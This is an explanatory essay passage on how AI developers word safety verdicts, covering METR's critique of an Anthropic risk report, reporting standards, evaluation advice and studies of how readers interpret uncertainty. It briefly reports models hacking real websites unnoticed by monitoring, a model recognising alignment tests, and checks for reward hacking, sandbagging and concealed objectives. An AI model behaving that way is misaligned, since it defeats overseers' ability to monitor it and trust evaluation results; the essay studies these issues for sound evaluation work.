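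Anthropic's wording reflected this difference. The company was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4, which led to the precautionary decision described earlier, but it did rule out the need for them on Sonnet 4. Describing both models as "below the threshold" would have been accurate, but it would have hidden a reason for treating them differently.

The February report is less clear about which model the result describes. It prints Opus 4's score in the column for Opus 4.6, with a note that Anthropic did not run the trial on the newer model. The substitution does little harm here, because Opus 4.6 has the stronger safeguards anyway. It would be a serious problem if a developer used an old model's score to clear a new one.

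### The survey behind "very low"

The verdict on automated research depended on showing that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of Anthropic's own researchers. Some of the company's tests had become too easy to show this:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 21.24 of 45 solved on average |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
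| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, just above the 0.6 below which Anthropic would rule out parity with an entry-level researcher |
| Pace of improvement across models | Relatively steady, with low confidence |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None of the participants believed" that the model met the threshold |

The survey therefore became the main evidence. It asked whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on the survey questions and other unpublished material, found several problems with it:

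| Feature of the survey | Effect |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 49 |
| Anthropic followed up with the five people who first gave a different answer | The number of reassuring answers could rise but not fall |
| The title named the safety level in question, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" | Staff may have leaned towards answers that ruled the level out |

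Anthropic explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately, because its own experiments had shown that people are poor at estimating AI's effect on their work.

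One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a "no". METR more accurately reports that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up. The correction changes the count very little, since at most one of the sixteen could have thought the model met the threshold. The lack of lower answer options matters more, because even sixteen clear answers of "below 50 per cent" would not show that the chance was very low.

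METR published two versions of its review. The original, which it recommends to readers, covers the report as Anthropic first issued it and lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version drops that issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. Anyone citing METR's ratings therefore needs to say which version they used.

### True conclusions and supported ones

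METR still agreed with Anthropic's verdict. Its ratings of three claims show where the argument was weak:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Agrees |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but doubted that the conclusion followed from the premise. An AI system could carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation but could speed up progress enormously. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as weapons research, without arguing that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought the proxy was probably sound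 but wanted to see the argument.

METR agreed with the "very low" verdict largely because of evidence that wasn't in the original report. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the original report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

A report supports a conclusion if its evidence would justify a reader in believing it, so a conclusion can be true but unsupported. For example, the coding agent may well have no concealed objective, but its good behavior in trials would not be enough evidence to conclude that.

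The difference matters most for the next model. If Anthropic's staff thought a later model had a 40 per cent chance of replacing an entry-level researcher, the same survey would produce the same reassuring answers. A company also can't rely on months of uneventful public use when deciding whether to release a model, because that evidence is available only after the release.

A developer may know more than it publishes. Anthropic gave METR further details, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR considered them meaningful evidence of lower risk but still needed outside evidence to accept that the risk was "very low". The problem was also limited to this part of Anthropic's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the same model, found the evidence "generally clearly represented", although more analysis would have helped in places.

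### What changed in August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, on 14 August 2026. Anthropic raised its verdict on misalignment, the threat it called sabotage in February's report, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

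According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's argument led to a risk rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Publishing both ratings lets readers see how much of the verdict is a margin for doubt. Mowshowitz agrees with the margin but finds parts of the argument weak, especially the assumption that Anthropic's monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a later review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

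The August report also revealed that one of the grounds for a February verdict was partly false. The verdict that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible" relied partly on filters that check conversations in real time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the result as a retroactive downgrade of the verdict.

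Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, so honest attestation was not enough. A program could have compared the number of chats with the number of filter results, which would have made "the filters run on every chat" a machine-checked claim.

ai.rud.is writes that the verdict for automated research "stays at 'low'", although it was "very low" in February's summary. The February report used both phrases, so readers can't tell from the wording alone whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen.

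### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to SiliconANGLE, the August report described Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The public report said that AI had significantly sped up research at Anthropic, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and that the company was less confident in this assessment than before.

The private version was less confident. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

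At 1.97, the indicator was 1.5 per cent below the threshold, which is a small distance for something so hard to measure. Suppose that the errors in such an estimate follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure), and that nothing else is known about the speed-up:

| Estimated speed-up | Chance that the true figure is 2 or more |
|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.003% |
| 1.70 | 7% |
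| 1.97 | 44% |

"Not yet by a factor of 2" would describe all three estimates, but only the first comes close to ruling out a doubling. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high. Correcting for that would lower the 44 per cent, but it would still be far above the figure in the first row.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the July 2026 policy measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and requires AI to be a plausible cause. Since expected acceleration also counts, a company at 1.97 times that rate and still accelerating could soon meet the threshold, whereas a company at 1.2 times might be years away. A verdict of "not yet" covers both companies, although an early warning is supposed to distinguish them.

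There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's wording, since the public sentence may have been literally correct, and it included a warning about confidence. METR considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, but it agrees with Anthropic that their catastrophic risk was low. The disagreement is therefore about the early warning.

After METR's reports came out, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of their conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he thinks AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". That uncertainty is a reason to avoid a phrase that places the speed-up above or below a threshold. Anthropic could have written that its central estimate was just under 2, that the true figure was probably lower, and that it might already be higher.

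As with SSL Labs' grades, a reader also needs to know which version of the rules applied. Mowshowitz notes that the August report used new, more detailed definitions. Mowshowitz accepts the definition for automated research but worries that the definition for new biological weapons now considers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts.

### The STREAM standard

Several of these problems would be easier to spot if reports had to include the same details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

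| Category | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability |
| Construction and grading | How often human graders agreed with each other |
| Elicitation | Which techniques the testers used to draw out the model's full ability |
| Performance | The number of runs and the uncertainty in the score |
| Baseline | How well people did on the test |
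| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to one test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough description of a bad test can score well.

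In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took the best score that any report achieved on each of the 23 criteria:

| Best score in any of the three reports | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Fully met | 8 |
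| Partly met | 8 |
| Not met | 7 |

No single report did as well as this combination. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. The Opus 4 report's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19.

One of Reed and colleagues' examples shows how a missing detail can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it had used an easier version with one correct answer per question. On the version the test's makers recommend, where a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

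Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. A score below that of experts is a natural reason to rule out a risk, so the missing baseline concealed that these tests could no longer provide one. (The virology comparison is imperfect, because the experts took the harder version.)

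All three reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and specific conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. The last omission matters most for a verdict, because without those conditions a reader can't tell whether any plausible result would have made the verdict less favourable.

The comparison is limited evidence of current practice. It covers three reports from spring 2025, all published before the STREAM standard existed, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has since become more detailed. They also helped write STREAM and accept that other people might score some criteria differently. But they chose some of the most detailed reports of the time and let the companies comment on the scores, so the comparison probably makes the industry's 2025 reporting look better than it was.

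### Stating the claim and checking the result

OpenAI gave simpler advice in May 2026. It recommends that an evaluation report state the claim that the test was designed to support and the evidence that the result is valid. The advice is for outside evaluators, but a developer can apply it to its own reports. Each kind of claim needs a different test:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | Give it the best tools, prompts and computing budget that a capable user would have |
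| One model is better than another | Keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same |
| The safeguards withstand attack | Use the strongest credible attack from the kind of attacker in question |

When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance with that budget, not as the limit of the model's ability. A developer that reports "below the threshold" should therefore state whether the score was still rising with more computing power.

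To show that a result is valid, evaluators should check for reward hacking, refusals, faulty tasks, test material in the training data, and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's best example of such a check is a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of those runs its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control runs. Apollo reported both results, so readers could see why the correct answers were less reassuring than they seemed.

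The advice does not cover how to test whether a model is misaligned, so it would not resolve the coding agent's last criterion. It also recommends that evaluators of OpenAI's models include a baseline run with Codex, the company's own coding tool. This is sensible for making the test realistic, but it gives the developer some influence over the test.

Anthropic's February verdict on automated research was that the risk of a catastrophe "is very low, due to the capability limitations noted above". A version that follows OpenAI's advice could read:

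> We think Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, probably could not replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. Our automated tests no longer rule this out, so we rely mainly on a survey of 16 staff, some of whose experience was with earlier versions of the model. Eleven first put the chance below 50 per cent, the lowest answer available. After we contacted the other five, four agreed and one did not answer directly. The survey does not show that the chance is very low. We have not assessed whether the model could greatly speed up research that people still direct, or whether AI research is a good proxy for other fields.

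To meet STREAM's standard as well, Anthropic would have to state how many staff would have had to disagree to change the verdict. Later in the spring, it could also have published a dated update citing METR's tests and the months of public use. That evidence would have given "very low" much stronger support.

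## What do readers make of caps, intervals and lists?

The reworded verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate than "very low", but it is much longer, and readers may misunderstand it. No published experiment seems to have tested how people read AI safety verdicts written as caps, intervals or lists. The closest evidence comes from climate reports, official statistics, laboratory games and audit opinions.

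### Probability phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives phrases such as "very likely" an official numerical meaning. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the phrases, some could also open the official table of meanings at any time, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each phrase.

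| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without a range in the text | Median reading with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a range in the text, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Access to the official table helped only a little. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest values they thought each phrase could mean. For these four phrases, 6 per cent of those ranges agreed fully with the official ones without the table, and 14 per cent did with it. Printing the range in the sentence worked better and cut the share of best estimates outside the official meaning from 53 to 41 per cent.

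Some of the "unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, which may have pushed readers' interpretations of them towards the middle. But everyone read the same sentences, so the double negatives don't explain why the printed ranges helped.

A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in all 25 samples read the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. The journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27 per cent of participants understood the phrases as intended, compared with 40 per cent when the numbers were beside them.

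If people read safety verdicts in the same way, they will overestimate or underestimate the risk depending on the claim. They would overestimate it if they took "very unlikely to cause harm" to mean a 33 per cent chance of harm, and underestimate it if they took "very likely to help an attacker" to mean a 70 per cent chance. Anthropic's phrase "very low" is not on the IPCC's scale, and nobody seems to have measured how people read it in a risk report.

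A developer could define its phrases in a glossary, but the result for the IPCC's table suggests that few readers would benefit. The choice of definitions also matters. Budescu describes an alternative set based on everyday American use of the four phrases. Among Australian and British readers, about 40 per cent of interpretations matched those definitions, against 26 per cent for the official ones.

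Budescu and colleagues also advise authors to define an event precisely before giving its probability, because readers may otherwise disagree about what the event is as well as what the probability phrase means. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had this difficulty with "severe harm".

### Ranges, vague caveats and trust

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In one text, an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

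The table gives the combined effects, in standard deviations, compared with showing the figure alone. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | About 0 | −0.21 |

The vague sentence reduced trust more than the range did and gave readers less information. A boilerplate caveat such as "results may not reflect real-world performance" could well have the same effect. The word "estimated" had no noticeable effect, since people who read it considered the number just as certain as people who saw no qualification did.

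The researchers repeated the test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain, by 0.19 standard deviations, and did not measurably reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 10,519 people, found that giving a range around COVID-19 statistics may slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source.

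When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a number, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. Participants noticed the range but, without context, apparently could not tell whether it was wide. Similarly, a reader of METR's 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol might notice the interval without realising how wide "5 to 40 hours" is.

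Reactions also vary from person to person. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, reports that across several studies 25 to 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These experiments mostly concern official statistics with a well-understood margin of error, whereas most of the doubt about the coding agent concerns the quality of the evidence. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials, with 2,140 Americans, that are closer to this case. All participants saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Those who also learned that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less (by 0.25 standard deviations) than those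 who saw no quality rating, and thought eye protection less effective (by 0.19).

The drop in trust is a sensible response to weak evidence, but it gives developers a reason to leave the rating out. An assessor who marks clean training as "attested" may look worse than a competitor who has the same letter from a developer but doesn't disclose the source of the claim.

### What readers infer from silence

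In theory, developers should not be able to mislead customers by leaving out bad results. Suppose an agent's safety is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally common, and its developer can publish the number or stay silent but cannot lie. If customers assumed that silent developers had average agents, at 3, every developer with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The average among the silent ones would then be 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. The average would fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish. Only developers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so customers would correctly treat silence as the worst possible result.

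Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a simple game in which a sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. A company that buys a coding agent gets little such feedback, because it may never learn whether an omitted criterion held.

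A developer may also publish no result for a safety criterion because it hasn't tested for it. Suppose half of all agents meet a criterion, 60 per cent of developers test for it, and those who test publish only passes. Out of 100 agents, 30 pass and have published results. Of the other 70, 30 failed and 40 went untested, of which 20 meet the criterion. An agent without a published result therefore has a 29 per cent chance of meeting it (20 out of 70). A reader who ignores the fact that developers publish only passes would put the chance at 50 per cent.

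Someone who reads "the agent passed all eight criteria" may never learn that there were ten. *Fault Trees* tested how well people notice such gaps, using diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagrams had between four and eight branches, one of which was "all other problems". When the researchers removed some of the other branches, people should have given that one more weight, but both students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to what was missing. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

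In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some of their 1,261 participants about half the information relevant to a decision. These participants tended to assume they had enough.

Assessors therefore can't rely on readers, even expert ones, to allow for unassessed criteria that a report leaves out. The safest remedy is to list those criteria as "unassessed" in the same table as the passes and to give the total, as in "eight of ten". It also helps if someone other than the developer sets the list of criteria in advance, because readers can then compare it with the report. A developer who had seen the agent fail a test could leave out that row without stating anything false, but would have to lie to mark it "unassessed".

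### Grades, audit opinions and model cards

Investors sometimes ask auditors for a grade instead of a plain pass. Bowlin, Pickerd and Rimkus (2025), in *The Merits of a Pass-Fail Audit Report*, tried this in a game with 264 online participants, grouped into threes of a manager, an auditor and an investor. The manager and auditor agreed on a reported value for an asset, the auditor gave an opinion on whether that value was reasonable, and the investor decided how many of 100 points to invest. The asset's true value, from 1 to 100, was the percentage chance that the investor would win and receive 1.5 times the stake, so investing gained points on average only if the true value was above 66.

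| Opinions open to the auditor | Extra points invested for each extra point of reported value | Points misallocated, on average |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable" only | 0.82 | 36.5 |
| "Reasonable" or "not reasonable" | 0.67 | 36.8 |
| A rating from 1 to 10 | 0.31 | 43.1 |

Misallocated points are those invested in a bad asset or held back from a good one. An investor who always invested 50 points would misallocate 50, so the ratings took away about half of investors' advantage over that rule. The reported values were about the same under all three systems.

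The ratings did harm because investors treated them as a score for the asset. If an auditor gives 10 out of 10 to a low reported value, the asset is almost certainly poor, but investors put in more points for higher ratings whatever the reported value. An evaluator who writes "not acceptable, confidence 9 out of 10" could cause the same confusion by placing a high number next to a bad result.

The experiment supports pass-or-fail opinions less strongly. Decisions were not measurably better when "not reasonable" was allowed than when every opinion was the same and so carried no information. The participants were also playing an abstract game, and the ratings were of somebody else's figure. A grade for the system itself, like SSL Labs' B, might affect decisions differently.

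Studies disagree about how much readers respond to qualified audit opinions. Chen and Zhang, in *If Leases are not Capitalized*, found that a qualified opinion made 68 MBA students significantly less willing to invest. Lin, Tang and Xiao found that Chinese users thought a qualified opinion made accounts somewhat less credible, but it did not significantly change their investment or credit decisions.

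Readers are more likely to miss a warning when it appears below a favourable headline. Companies listed in the United States effectively cannot file accounts with a qualified opinion, so auditors sometimes add explanatory language to a clean one. UT Austin's *Investors May Be Missing Hidden Warnings in Audit Reports* (2015) describes research showing that companies are significantly more likely to later correct accounts that carry this language. Yet earlier studies cited by Jarvinen, Myllymaki and colleagues found that users mainly look at the opinion and the name of the audit firm. This is a reason to put a limit such as "supervised use only" in the headline.

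Research on AI documentation has mostly examined what it contains and whether people want it. A model card is a short document that describes an AI model and its uses. One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that some people read all the documentation and others read it only when they run into a problem. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards and added detailed ones to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads rose somewhat afterwards, but this doesn't show that anybody understood the cards. For safety cases, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* records which methods practitioners have used, including some for understanding residual risk, but does not test what readers conclude.

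A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could give each participant one of the three reports below, or a fourth that leaves out the last two criteria, and ask whether they would use the agent, how likely each criterion is to hold, and what they would check next. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups requires about 250 people in each, so four groups would need about 1,000. Some participants should be people who approve software for a living.

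### Three reports on the same agent

With a cap, the assessor of the coding agent might write:

> The agent is rated for supervised use only, so an engineer must read every change before approving it. Without caps, the rating would be "routine use". Each of three gaps limits the rating to supervised use: nobody has measured how often the reviewers are wrong, independently checked the developer's statement about training, or assessed whether the agent has a concealed objective.

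With intervals, the report would be:

> At least eight of the ten required criteria hold, if the machine checks and the reviewers were right. Because all ten are required, the verdict could be anything from "not safe" to "safe". The reviewers found no harm in 200 randomly chosen trial changes. The upper 95 per cent limit on the share of harmful changes in the trial is 1.5 per cent if the reviewers notice all harm, and 2.5 per cent if they notice 60 per cent of it.

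And with a list of residual claims:

> The agent passed eight of the ten required criteria, six by machine check and two by human review. Safe use also depends on these claims, in order of importance:
>
> 1. The agent has no concealed objective. Nobody has assessed this, and no known method would fully settle it. If it is false, the trial results are unreliable.
> 2. The approving engineers stop at least 98 per cent of harmful changes. Nobody has measured this, but planting disguised harmful changes would give a figure.
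> 3. The reviewers notice most harmful changes and false explanations. Nobody has measured this either, but the same method would work.
> 4. The developer did not train the agent on the company's tests. The developer asserts this in a letter. New tests would largely settle it.
> 5. Only engineers can write to the approval database. The proof about the approval gate does not cover this. Inspecting the database's permissions would settle it.

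The top row of the comparison is a prediction based on the related experiments, since nobody has tested these reports on readers:

| | Cap | Intervals | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a hurried reader would conclude | We can use it if an engineer reads every change | It scored at least eight out of ten, so it is nearly safe | It passed eight, and the rest is small print |
| What an expert could check | Whether the assessor followed the rules for caps | The sample, the arithmetic and the assumed catch rate | Each claim, using the suggested method |
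| What is lost | Whether supervised use is safe if the engineers miss harm | Which criteria are open and what follows if they fail | A conclusion about what to do |
| How a developer could improve its appearance | Get a gap reclassified | Add easy criteria | Surround serious claims with trivial ones |

The interval is the easiest to manipulate. If the developer persuades the company to add ten simple machine-checked criteria that the agent already meets, "between eight and ten out of ten" becomes "between 18 and 20 out of 20". The lower end rises from 80 to 90 per cent, although the same two criteria are still open and the agent is no safer.

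Small changes of this kind can't move a cap, but a developer gains a lot by crossing a boundary. The company's cap on an unassessed criterion is looser when no adequate method exists, so a developer that expected to fail a test could argue that the test was inadequate. It could also propose obvious planted changes for measuring the reviewers' error rate, which would make the reviewers look reliable and lift that cap.

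A developer could make a list of doubts look better by splitting the minor ones into many entries and merging the serious ones into a line about "general limitations of testing". *Fault Trees* found that people considered a cause more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one, so five entries about log formats might draw attention away from a single entry about concealed objectives.

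### Deciding and investigating

A manager who must decide today whether to use the agent will probably find the cap most useful, because it specifies a permitted use. But the caps are based on a particular tolerance for harm, which the manager may not share. A hospital might consider supervised use of an agent too risky, even if a games company would be happy with it.

Intervals help with a yes-or-no decision that depends on a rate. If the company can tolerate harm in 3 per cent of changes before approval, the limit of 2.5 per cent is low enough, provided that the reviewers notice at least 60 per cent of harmful changes and the agent behaves as it did in the trial. If the company can tolerate only 2 per cent, the reviewers have to notice about 75 per cent, and the manager needs to find out whether they do. The range from "not safe" to "safe" does not help a manager. The list contains more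 of what the manager needs to know, but someone still has to judge whether the open claims matter for this company.

The list is better for an engineer choosing what to examine next. It shows that somebody could probably inspect the database's permissions in an afternoon, whereas a blind trial with planted objectives might take months. The capped report omits the database because the approval gate counts as machine-checked. Intervals can help the engineer plan a review. If the reviewers notice 60 per cent of harmful changes, reading another 200 clean changes would lower the limit from 2.5 to about 1.2 per cent.

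What to examine first also depends on the engineer's aim. Each of the three gaps in the capped report limits the agent to supervised use by itself, so closing one or two of them would not change the verdict. An engineer who wants approval for routine use should therefore find out early whether anyone can close the hardest gap, the concealed objective. An engineer who wants to prevent harm during supervised use should start by measuring how many harmful changes the approving engineers stop. Only the list shows that this figure is missing.
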